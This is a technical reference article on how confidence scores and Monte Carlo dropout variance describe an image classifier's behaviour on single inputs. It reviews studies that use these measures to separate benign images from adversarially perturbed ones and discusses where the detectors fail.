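# Confidence score and output variance as descriptions of how an image classifier behaves on an input

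## The two numbers and how they are computed

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten handwritten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Its accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, which describes its behaviour over a whole collection but not on any single image. For single images, researchers compute other numbers from the network's output. One measures how far the leading class is ahead of the runner-up. Another measures how often the label changes when researchers randomly disable parts of the network and run it again on the same picture.

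Much of the interest in such numbers comes from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to change the classifier's label. If altered images gave systematically different numbers from ordinary ones, a simple check could flag them. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared five measures for this purpose, kept two, and sorted images into four categories by whether each measure was high or low. This section starts with the paper's definitions because they are explicit, though some have consequences that are easy to miss.

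### From image to label

The network takes in pixel values and passes them through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before and applies a simple function to it. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_C)]

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and C is the number of classes. The label is the class with the largest logit, and therefore the largest probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

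The outputs are loosely called probabilities. They are positive and sum to one, but the formula does not guarantee that a class with an output of 0.9 is correct 90% of the time.

### Benign and adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues call an input benign if the classifier labels it correctly, and adversarial if it is a benign input plus a minor perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Both definitions depend on the particular classifier. A picture to which an attacker has added noise is still benign if the classifier labels it correctly, while an unaltered natural photograph that the classifier gets wrong is neither benign nor adversarial.

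On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two networks in the study had accuracies of 88.2% and 86.9%, so about one test image in eight falls into the leftover group. With these images left out, every benign example is classified correctly and every adversarial example incorrectly. A measure that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting errors in general rather than tampering, and comparing only those groups cannot show which.

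Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, concede that no precise definition of an adversarial example exists. They say the most common one requires an input that is close to a real image and that the network labels wrongly with a high score. The 2020 definition does not require a high score, which matters a great deal for a measure of confidence because altered images that have only just changed label also count as adversarial.

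### Confidence from one ordinary run

The confidence score (PCS) is the probability of the classifier's first choice minus that of its second:

PCS = p(first choice) − p(second choice)

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a PCS of 0.02, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.95. Zhang and colleagues use the first pair to illustrate how a typical attack ends. The attack lowers the probability of the true class step by step until it drops to 0.49 and another class reaches 0.51. The attack stops once the label changes, which is why such an image has a low PCS.

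Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, list the same quantity as "softmax margin", along with two related scores. One of them, the top-class probability (MSP), is the probability of the most probable class. With two classes, MSP carries the same information as PCS, because PCS = 2 × MSP − 1. With more classes, images with the same MSP can have different PCS. If two classes have probability 0.5 each, MSP is 0.5 and PCS is 0. If one class has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, MSP is still 0.5 but PCS is 0.49, because the second most probable class has a probability of only 0.01.

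The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, before the softmax. The largest probability divided by the second largest equals exp(margin), so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 correspond to a margin of 0.04, and probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02 to a margin of 3.88. The logit margin can still distinguish images when their PCS values are almost equal because they are close to 1. In a two-class problem, a margin of 10 gives a PCS of about 0.9999, and a margin of 20 gives a PCS so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. Temperature scaling is a common adjustment that divides all logits by the same constant to make the probabilities more realistic. Cattelan and Silva note that it leaves the ranking of images by logit margin unchanged; with more than two classes, it may change the ranking by MSP or PCS.

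Zhang and colleagues interpret PCS as a proxy for distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. PCS is zero on the boundary. Away from it, how well PCS tracks distance depends on how fast the outputs change as the image changes, which PCS does not measure. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) shows this with an example. Let one logit be A − n·t, where t is the distance moved in a chosen direction, and let the other be zero. The margin at the starting point is A and the boundary is at distance A/n, so the boundary can be arbitrarily close however large the margin is. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, an image with a PCS of 0.9999 is 0.001 away from a change of label.

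A constructed classifier proves only that this can happen. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee about logits, that a label can flip only if the margin is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits. How much a small change in the image changes the logits varies from network to network.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measured how well the logit margin works as a proxy for an image's distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. This distance generally can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so they estimated it for 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. They tested 32 classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images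 to make the network more robust. For each classifier, they ranked the images by distance and by logit margin, then compared the rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was above 0.7 for 29 of the 32 classifiers.

So on most of those networks the logit margin is a fairly good guide to which images lie nearer the boundary, but on a couple it is a poor one. This result may not carry over to PCS on ordinary networks, because the measurements used the logit margin rather than PCS. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that the distance may mean little for fragile networks, on which practically every image is close to the boundary.

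### Monte Carlo dropout

PCS comes from one network with one fixed set of weights. Training on the same data could have produced other weights, and on some images those other networks would give other answers. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that people often mistake softmax output for confidence on exactly this point. In their sketch, an input far from all training data receives its class with probability 1, even though the functions compatible with the training data spread out widely there. Their remedy reuses dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Normally one turns dropout off once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

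1. Take a network trained with dropout and an image.
2. For each unit in the layers with dropout, draw a random zero or one. Set the output of every unit that draws a zero to zero.
3. Run the image through what remains and record the probabilities and the label.
4. Repeat with fresh draws until there are T runs, then summarise how much they differ.

Each pattern of disabled units is equivalent to a different set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that the runs can be treated as samples from an approximate probability distribution over weights, given the training data. Such measures are therefore called "Bayesian uncertainty".

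Their demonstration used a digit classifier and twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated a little further than the last, with 100 dropout runs per image. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. On the middle images, the softmax output for the leading class varied between runs over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The spread across the 100 runs showed that a single run on these images could easily have given a high output by chance.

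There are several ways to boil such a scatter down to one number. The variation ratio (VR) looks only at labels. It is the share of dropout runs that disagree with the label most common among those runs:

VR = 1 − (runs that return the most common label) / T

The variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO) replaces the most common label with the label that the unaltered network gives when dropout is off:

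VRO = 1 − (runs that return the original label) / T

If 36 of 50 runs predict a class other than the original label, VRO is 36/50 = 0.72. VR depends on which classes those 36 runs predict. If they all predict the same class, that class is the most common, only 14 runs differ from it, and VR is 14/50 = 0.28. If they are spread evenly over the nine other classes of a ten-class problem, four runs each, the original label is still the most common with 14 runs, and VR is also 0.72. VRO alone therefore cannot show whether the altered versions of the network mostly predict one other class or scatter across many.

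VRO is never smaller than VR, because the original label cannot be more common among the dropout runs than the most common label. The gap is widest in a case that Zhang and colleagues use to explain why they prefer VRO, in which the original label is wrong and every dropout run is right. The runs all agree, so VR is 0, but they all differ from the original label, so VRO is 1. Only VRO indicates a problem here, but it does not show whether the original label or the dropout runs are wrong. VR and VRO would also be 0 and 1 if the original label were right and every dropout run gave the same wrong label.

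Softmax variance uses the probabilities instead of the labels. For each class one takes the variance of its probability across the dropout runs, then averages over the classes. In the notation of Smith and Gal, with pᵢⱼ for the probability of class j on run i and p̂ⱼ for its mean over all T runs:

softmax variance = (1/C) Σⱼ (1/T) Σᵢ (pᵢⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

These measures do not always rise and fall together, as an example with two classes shows. Suppose the probability of the first class alternates between 0.51 and 0.49 on one image. Half the runs return one label and half the other, so VR is 0.5, the highest value possible with two classes. The mean probability is 0.5, every run is 0.01 away from it, and the variance is 0.0001. On a second image, suppose the probability alternates between 0.99 and 0.55. Every run returns the first class, so VR is 0. But the mean is 0.77, every run is 0.22 away from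 it, and the variance is 0.0484, which is 484 times as large as on the first image. The first image is therefore less stable than the second by VR but more stable by softmax variance.

The variation ratio has more than one version. The values above use each run's most probable class as its label, as Zhang and colleagues do. Another version draws the label at random according to the run's probabilities, which would give the second image a score of about 0.23 instead of 0.

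Averaging over classes also makes the softmax variance depend on the number of classes. Suppose half the runs assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign probability 1 to another. The variance is then 0.25 with two classes, 0.05 with ten and 0.0005 with a thousand, because the remaining classes each contribute zero to the average. A cut-off chosen on one dataset is therefore meaningless on another with a different number of classes.

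How often real images behave like these constructed ones has to be measured. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the standard deviation across dropout runs and mutual information, an entropy-based measure of disagreement between runs, ranked samples almost identically, with Kendall correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. This suggests that measures computed from probabilities agree closely, at least on genomic data. The result doesn't apply to VR and VRO, which use only the predicted labels.

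### Settings and cost

VRO is meant to measure how sensitive the answer is to the weights, rather than how near the input is to a boundary the weights have fixed, as PCS is. Unlike PCS, VRO depends on settings that the experimenter chooses. One is the dropout rate, the share of units switched off. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026), which studied pulse signals rather than images, found that the entropy of the averaged prediction rose as the rate went from zero to 0.5 to 0.8. But Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on a regression task and found the uncertainty almost indistinguishable once training had converged. Another setting is which layers use dropout. Smith and Gal applied it only to the layers they had retrained, at the end of a network whose earlier layers stayed fixed, so their runs could differ only in what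 those last layers did.

The number of runs varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues used 50 on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 100 on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Smith and Gal used 20. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites earlier work for 50 as a reasonable compromise between quality and computing time. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found that using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference to its results. That finding concerns means and standard deviations, but the standard error of VRO can be calculated directly. If the runs are independent, a VRO of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 runs and about 0.045 with 100. This is easily precise enough to tell 0.1 from 0.8, but not to sort images that fall close to a cut-off.

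PCS requires one run, which the classifier has to make anyway to produce a label. VRO requires 50 to 100 more. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the runs can happen in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow, but the total computation still does. Cattelan and Silva left such methods out of their comparison partly because of the added computation.

### AUROC

Most of the literature uses the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a number such as PCS separates two groups of images. The AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group has a higher score than a random member of the other. For example, if three benign images have PCS values of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, and two adversarial images have 0.40 and 0.02, the benign image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.30 against 0.40. The AUROC is therefore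 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, which matters for VRO because 50 runs allow only 51 different values. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score separates the groups in the opposite direction from the one assumed.

An AUROC can be interpreted only if we know which two groups it compares. Zhang and colleagues compare benign and adversarial examples, Cattelan and Silva compare correct and incorrect predictions, and Ngnawé and colleagues compare images whose predicted class can be changed by an attack of a given strength with images whose predicted class cannot. A score may separate one of these pairs well and the others badly.

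Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but using the score as an alarm does, and even a score with a good AUROC can then raise many false alarms. For one of the classifiers that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the logit margin picked out vulnerable images with an AUROC of 0.95. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of them, it also flagged 31% of the images that the attack could not flip. For another classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83, catching 95% of the vulnerable images meant also flagging 83% of the images that the attack could not flip.

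## What dropout variance responds to: digits, cats and dogs

Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images. Researchers often imagine this manifold as a thin curved surface containing the tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements that look like natural pictures. Training images come from this surface, so training determines how the classifier behaves on and near it. Further away, many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well give different outputs. Each dropout run uses different weights, so the outputs should vary more on adversarial images than on ordinary ones.

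Smith and Gal use disagreement between runs because they see no good way to measure an image's distance to the surface directly, which would be simpler. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, and models that estimate how probable an image is are hard to scale to large images. For disagreement to work as a substitute, it has to be high off the surface and low on it, even on natural images that are hard to classify.

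### Lack of knowledge and ambiguous data

A classifier can be uncertain because it has seen too little relevant data to determine its weights well (epistemic uncertainty) or because the data are ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). Smith and Gal illustrate the second kind with a coin flip, for which the best possible prediction is 50:50 however many flips one has seen. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous in the same way.

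Predictive entropy does not distinguish between these causes. To compute it, one averages the class probabilities over the dropout runs and takes the entropy of the average:

H(p̂) = −Σⱼ p̂ⱼ log p̂ⱼ

The entropy of the average probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693. The entropy reaches this maximum when every run gives both classes a probability of 0.5. It also does so when half the runs give the first class a probability of 1 and the other half give it 0, because the average is still 0.5 even though the two halves make opposite predictions.

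Mutual information separates these cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs:

MI = H(p̂) − (1/T) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

When every run returns 0.5, MI is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. When half the runs return 0 and half return 1, each run has zero entropy and MI is 0.693. MI is the expected amount of information about the weights gained from learning the image's true label. Smith and Gal expected both MI and predictive entropy to rise on images far from the manifold, but only predictive entropy to rise on ambiguous natural images. A detector that used predictive entropy to find images far from the manifold would therefore also flag ambiguous handwriting by mistake.

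*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that MI measures divergence rather than ignorance. When all the runs agree about an image unlike anything in the training data, MI is zero, even though the training data provide very little information about such an image.

### From mutual information to softmax variance

Several earlier detectors used softmax variance, which Smith and Gal consider ad hoc but fairly effective. They explain its success with a series expansion. Near p = 1, log p is approximately p − 1. With this substitution, the entropy of a prediction becomes 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², and

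MI ≈ Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ² − p̂ⱼ² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of class j's probability across the runs, so the leading term of MI is C times the softmax variance.

The approximation is rough, because most class probabilities are nowhere near 1. Expanding the entropy around the average prediction instead, to second order, gives

MI ≈ ½ Σⱼ (variance of class j) / p̂ⱼ

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a second-order expansion of the entropy to split MI into one contribution per class. Each contribution is proportional to the class's variance divided by its average probability, p̂ⱼ, so a given variance counts for more in a class with a low average. With two classes, a variance of v in each contributes about 2v to MI if the average probabilities are both 0.5, but about 10.5v if they are 0.95 and 0.05. In the earlier example of an image whose leading class alternates between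 0.99 and 0.55, MI is 0.167. Smith and Gal's leading term gives 0.097, and the expansion around the average gives 0.137.

So softmax variance is proportional to MI only among images with similar average predictions. The two can still rank inputs in much the same order, as *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* found for genomic samples. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) used the expansion to build a detector in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to choose which units to keep for each image so that the runs would differ as little as possible, on the premise that this would reduce the differences more for clean images than for attacked ones. Minimising MI directly was too hard, so they minimised the variance.

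### Blended digits and false certainty

Smith and Gal tested the difference between entropy and MI on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first mixes the pixels of two digits, which gives a double exposure that does not look like handwriting. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Mixing the compressed numbers of two digits and decoding the result gives something closer to a plausible digit of uncertain class. Smith and Gal assume these decoded images stay near the manifold.

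Predictive entropy was high along both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. MI stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder blend but had a clear peak in the middle of the pixel blend. The pattern held at the halfway point for 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes, where MI distinguished the two kinds of blend and entropy did not.

This is good evidence that MI responds to unfamiliar images rather than ambiguous ones, at least on digits. It also means that MI cannot identify an attack, because the pixel blends, which nobody had attacked, produced the high values that Smith and Gal expect from adversarial images.

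Smith and Gal also looked for places where the method fails. They used an autoencoder that compresses each digit to two numbers, so that every point on a two-dimensional map decodes to an image with its own MI and entropy. Near the training digits, MI was low everywhere, while entropy was high along the borders between classes. Farther out, the map had what they call "holes", regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network's confidence was very high. The network labelled one shapeless image a 2 with high confidence. In other large regions far from the training data, entropy was high but MI was low, so the runs gave similarly uncertain predictions.

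Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the dropout approximation. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data, but the dropout runs all vary the one set that training found, so they are too similar to each other. Pooling the runs of several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, removed some of the false certainty from the map. They judged this improvement by eye and warn that even an ensemble may not represent all the plausible weights. For a single dropout network, low variance can therefore mean either that the image is familiar or that it lies in a hole, and an attacker can search for holes.

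### Cats and dogs

Defences that work on MNIST often fail on other images, so Smith and Gal also used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with dropout followed by a new output layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) still uses nearly the same setup as a baseline, computing MI from 20 runs with dropout before the last layer.

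The attacks all use the gradient of the classifier's error to change pixels in ways that increase that error. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small ones, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. Each pixel could change by at most 5 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The comparison group contained unaltered test images and test images with random noise. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means that adversarial images tended to have higher uncertainty than the comparison images.

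| Attack and limit | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, average of dropout runs | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGM, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| FGM, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only MI was useful, but its AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 is modest, and on FGM images that had changed the label it was at chance (0.497 and 0.491). An entropy AUROC of 0.048 is far below chance and means that the adversarial image had the lower entropy in about 95% of pairs. On BIM and MIM images, a detector that flagged unusually confident predictions would have done much better than MI. But it would miss the low-PCS images left by an attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

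In Smith and Gal's experiments, BIM and MIM changed the label on 90% to 92% of images when dropout was on, and on 74% to 76% when it was off. These rates suggest that dropout made the networks easier to attack, although Smith and Gal say their results show the opposite.

The MI results have a more serious problem. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors:

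- The batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, were still in training mode. In that mode the rescaling depends on the other images in the same batch. The code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, so the detector could have picked up differences between batches.
- The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels covered a range of more than 200. This erased most of each picture and made the noisy images nearly identical, with very little disagreement between runs.
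- The attack software applied the softmax to outputs that were already probabilities, which weakened the attacks.

The clipping error favours MI directly because it fills part of the comparison group with images on which MI is artificially low. Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the test with a different score. They discarded the most uncertain images first and tracked accuracy on the rest, which should rise if the discarded images are mostly adversarial. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and MI did no better than entropy. They did not recompute the AUROC, so the table has no corrected values, but the original values are no longer evidence that MI detects attacks. The criticism does not apply to the experiments with blended digits.

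Before Smith and Gal's study, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They found that the one based on dropout variance was the strongest, but that an attacker who knew about it could defeat it.

### How a confident average limits disagreement

Smith and Gal point out a weakness in MI that follows from its definition. MI is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs. Entropy is never negative here, so MI cannot exceed predictive entropy. If the average prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, predictive entropy is 0.056, so MI is at most 0.056, compared with a possible maximum of 0.693. An attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore also forces MI down, even if it was not designed to affect MI.

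Feng and colleagues' experiments show how easily an attack can lower predictive entropy. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, discarded the most uncertain first and averaged accuracy over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5, a random one 50, and one that discarded every clean image before any attacked one 12.5. For a small dropout network on MNIST, predictive entropy scored 83.3 against a one-step attack but 24.6 against a 40-step attack. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network, the scores were 77.0 and 22.9. The 40-step attack was designed only to produce a wrong label, but it also generally gave the attacked images lower predictive entropy than the clean ones.

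The bound allows the pattern in the cats-and-dogs table, where adversarial images had lower entropy but higher MI. This can happen if MI in the comparison group is even lower, and the wrongly clipped images would contribute to the pattern.

A similar bound holds for VRO; the derivation is this reference's own, not Smith and Gal's. Let c be the label from the ordinary run and p the average probability of c over the dropout runs. A run can return a different label only if some other class is at least as probable as c. In that run c has a probability of at most 1/2, and the other classes together have at least 1/2. The share of runs that disagree is VRO, so the other classes have an average probability of at least VRO/2. That average is also 1 − p, and therefore

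VRO ≤ 2(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, at most a fifth of the runs can disagree. If p is 0.5 or less, the bound allows any value of VRO.

If one computed PCS from the averaged probabilities and got more than 0.7, with c as the top class, the probability of c would have to be above 0.7 and VRO below 0.6. With only two classes, the probability of c would have to be above 0.85 and VRO below 0.3.

In practice the bound does not apply, because PCS comes from the ordinary run, which can be confident about c while the dropout runs mostly favour other classes. With cut-offs of 0.7 for PCS and 0.6 for VRO, an image can be high on both (HH, in Zhang and colleagues' terms) only if the ordinary run differs from the average of the dropout runs. The two differed on real images in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, where the averaged predictions were less accurate than the ordinary ones. Smith and Gal thought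 this might be due to the high dropout rate.

### An attacked landmine image

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) report that uncertainty rises with the strength of the attack. They trained a ResNet on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They placed one dropout layer with a rate of 0.1 before the output layer and measured uncertainty as the variance over 100 runs.

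An unaltered picture of a grenade had an uncertainty of 0.222. A one-step attack with limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 raised it to 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555, and the network labelled all three versions a projectile. A multi-step attack raised it to 2.454 and 5.614, and the network labelled both versions a landmine. The other nine images shown in the study were not attacked, and the study reports no AUROC or false-alarm rate. One of the nine, a noisy training image that the network classified correctly, had an uncertainty of 0.839, higher than any of the one-step attacks produced. A cut-off low enough to catch those attacks would have flagged this image too.

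The values of 2.454 and 5.614 are also too large to be variances of probabilities, and most likely come from the logits. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and the sum of the variances over four classes cannot exceed 0.75. With dropout just before the output layer, each logit is a weighted sum of features, some of which drop out at random. If the output layer has no constant terms, doubling every feature doubles the gaps between the logits and quadruples their variance, but does not change the label of any single run, so VRO stays the same. The variance of the logits can therefore keep rising as an attack makes the network more confident, unlike the variance of the probabilities.

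Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They say they chose the dropout rate after limited experimentation, and that other attacks might not produce the same rise in variance.

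## Five measures compared on four classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared PCS with four measures computed from dropout runs: VRO, VR, predictive entropy and MI. For each classifier, they computed all five on the same 45,000 images, so the results are directly comparable.

### Classifiers and images

The four classifiers differ widely in size. LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, has 268 units and an accuracy of 99.0% on MNIST. NIN (short for "network in network") and ResNet-20 have 1,418 and 2,570 units and classify CIFAR-10 photographs. MobileNet has 38,904 units and sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. Its stated accuracy of 87.1% is the share of photographs for which the true class is among the five it rates most probable.

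For each classifier, the researchers used 9,000 test images that it labelled correctly as benign examples. This number does not fit the stated accuracies on CIFAR-10, where NIN gets about 8,820 of the 10,000 test images right and ResNet-20 about 8,690. Either some benign images came from elsewhere, perhaps the training set, or one of the published figures is slightly off. The shortfall is only 2% to 3% of the benign images, too small to change the results much.

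The researchers attacked every benign image in four ways, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples per classifier:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step gradient attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down.
- BIM is the many-step attack that Smith and Gal also used.
- DeepFool treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the image, works out where the nearest decision boundary would then be, moves the image there, and repeats this until the label changes.
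- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for an image that minimises the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the image still is from receiving a new label.

Two testing tools, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, supplied further adversarial examples. Both use fuzzing, a software-testing technique. They repeatedly mutate an image at random and keep the mutants that activate the network in new ways. The researchers ran DeepHunter with two definitions of novelty. Neuron coverage (NC) counts how many units have ever exceeded a threshold, here 0.75. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each unit's output range into 1,000 sections and counts how many sections the images have reached.

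For each classifier, the tools started from 500 benign images and ran for 5,000 iterations. The number of adversarial examples they produced ranged from 1,436 (TensorFuzz on LeNet-5) to 20,541 (DeepHunter with NC on MobileNet). Those 20,541 images derive from at most 500 originals, an average of at least 41 per original, so they are less varied than the same number of unrelated images would be.

### Separation of benign and attacked images

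Each AUROC in the study compares the 9,000 benign images with the 9,000 that one attack produced. None of the AUROCs include the images from the testing tools.

| Classifier | Attack | PCS | VRO | VR | Entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | BIM | 0.9998 | 0.9906 | 0.9072 | 0.8356 | 0.8152 |
| LeNet-5 | C&W | 1.0000 | 0.9908 | 0.9023 | 0.8286 | 0.8161 |
| LeNet-5 | DeepFool | 0.9944 | 0.9831 | 0.9347 | 0.8646 | 0.8478 |
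| LeNet-5 | FGSM | 0.9998 | 0.9874 | 0.9552 | 0.9009 | 0.8736 |
| NIN | BIM | 0.9995 | 0.9946 | 0.8857 | 0.8673 | 0.8695 |
| NIN | C&W | 0.9990 | 0.9944 | 0.8793 | 0.8599 | 0.8648 |
| NIN | DeepFool | 0.9979 | 0.9918 | 0.9144 | 0.8864 | 0.8851 |
| NIN | FGSM | 0.9943 | 0.9880 | 0.9397 | 0.9169 | 0.9154 |
| ResNet-20 | BIM | 0.9997 | 0.9820 | 0.8674 | 0.8462 | 0.8510 |
| ResNet-20 | C&W | 0.9988 | 0.9828 | 0.8587 | 0.8393 | 0.8459 |
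| ResNet-20 | DeepFool | 0.9980 | 0.9785 | 0.8802 | 0.8570 | 0.8623 |
| ResNet-20 | FGSM | 0.9923 | 0.9728 | 0.9074 | 0.8825 | 0.8824 |
| MobileNet | BIM | 0.9995 | 0.8667 | 0.8425 | 0.6877 | 0.6837 |
| MobileNet | C&W | 0.9680 | 0.8449 | 0.8273 | 0.6780 | 0.6735 |
| MobileNet | DeepFool | 0.7936 | 0.7747 | 0.7713 | 0.7403 | 0.7232 |
| MobileNet | FGSM | 0.9779 | 0.8793 | 0.8649 | 0.7275 | 0.7184 |

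PCS ranks first in every row, followed by VRO and then VR. On the three smaller networks, PCS and VRO are close to perfect. On MobileNet they are lower, with PCS ranging from 0.7936 to 0.9995 and VRO from 0.7747 to 0.8793.

PCS did best, and it takes the least computation. Zhang and colleagues still kept VRO as a second measure, because it was the best of the four that use dropout and because high confidence in one run doesn't guarantee agreement across many runs. They did not report an AUROC for PCS and VRO combined, so the comparison doesn't show whether VRO adds anything to PCS.

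The AUROCs of entropy and MI never differ by more than 0.028, and entropy's is higher in 11 of the 16 rows. Attacked images have higher entropy than clean ones in 68% to 92% of pairs here, whereas they usually had lower entropy in Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment. The higher entropy suggests that the attacks left the classifier without a clear top class.

### Average PCS and VRO by group

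The group means support that reading. Each cell gives the mean PCS and then the mean VRO.

| Images | LeNet-5 | NIN | ResNet-20 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.990 / 0.312 | 0.953 / 0.054 | 0.945 / 0.072 | 0.788 / 0.337 |
| BIM | 0.018 / 0.733 | 0.007 / 0.777 | 0.005 / 0.865 | 0.002 / 0.679 |
| C&W | 0.002 / 0.735 | 0.013 / 0.777 | 0.016 / 0.869 | 0.085 / 0.652 |
| DeepFool | 0.186 / 0.697 | 0.027 / 0.720 | 0.023 / 0.850 | 0.415 / 0.596 |
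| FGSM | 0.012 / 0.716 | 0.083 / 0.679 | 0.096 / 0.828 | 0.059 / 0.696 |
| DeepHunter, KMNC | 0.561 / 0.631 | 0.571 / 0.380 | 0.548 / 0.398 | 0.601 / 0.454 |
| DeepHunter, NC | 0.592 / 0.625 | 0.608 / 0.352 | 0.574 / 0.388 | 0.659 / 0.451 |
| TensorFuzz | 0.579 / 0.630 | 0.384 / 0.615 | 0.392 / 0.457 | 0.614 / 0.551 |

The benign VRO on LeNet-5 is 0.293 in the paper's text but 0.312 in its table. The higher figure appears again later, and the difference does not affect any conclusion.

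The main pattern Zhang and colleagues infer from these means is that benign images usually have high PCS and low VRO (HL), while adversarial images usually have low PCS and high VRO (LH). The means strongly support this pattern for the attacks on the three smaller networks. For instance, the C&W images on ResNet-20 have a mean PCS of 0.016, and since PCS is never negative, at most about 5% of them can have a PCS of 0.3 or more.

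The means are weaker evidence for MobileNet. With a mean PCS of 0.788, up to 70% of its benign images could fall below 0.7, the cut-off for a high PCS used later in the study. The true share is probably much smaller, but the study reports only means and variances for these groups, not the number of images in each category.

The pattern fits the images from the testing tools worst. Zhang and colleagues assign these images to LH too, because their PCS is lower and their VRO higher than for benign images. But on NIN, ResNet-20 and MobileNet, the DeepHunter images are closer on both measures to the benign means than to the C&W means. They are also widely scattered. On ResNet-20, the PCS of the images that DeepHunter found with NC has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.02 for the C&W images, so few of these DeepHunter images are close to their mean of 0.574.

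Across the groups, VRO tends to fall as PCS rises, which Zhang and colleagues call a tentative inverse correlation. The number of images that are high on both measures or low on both depends on how closely VRO and PCS are correlated within each group, which a correlation between group means does not establish.

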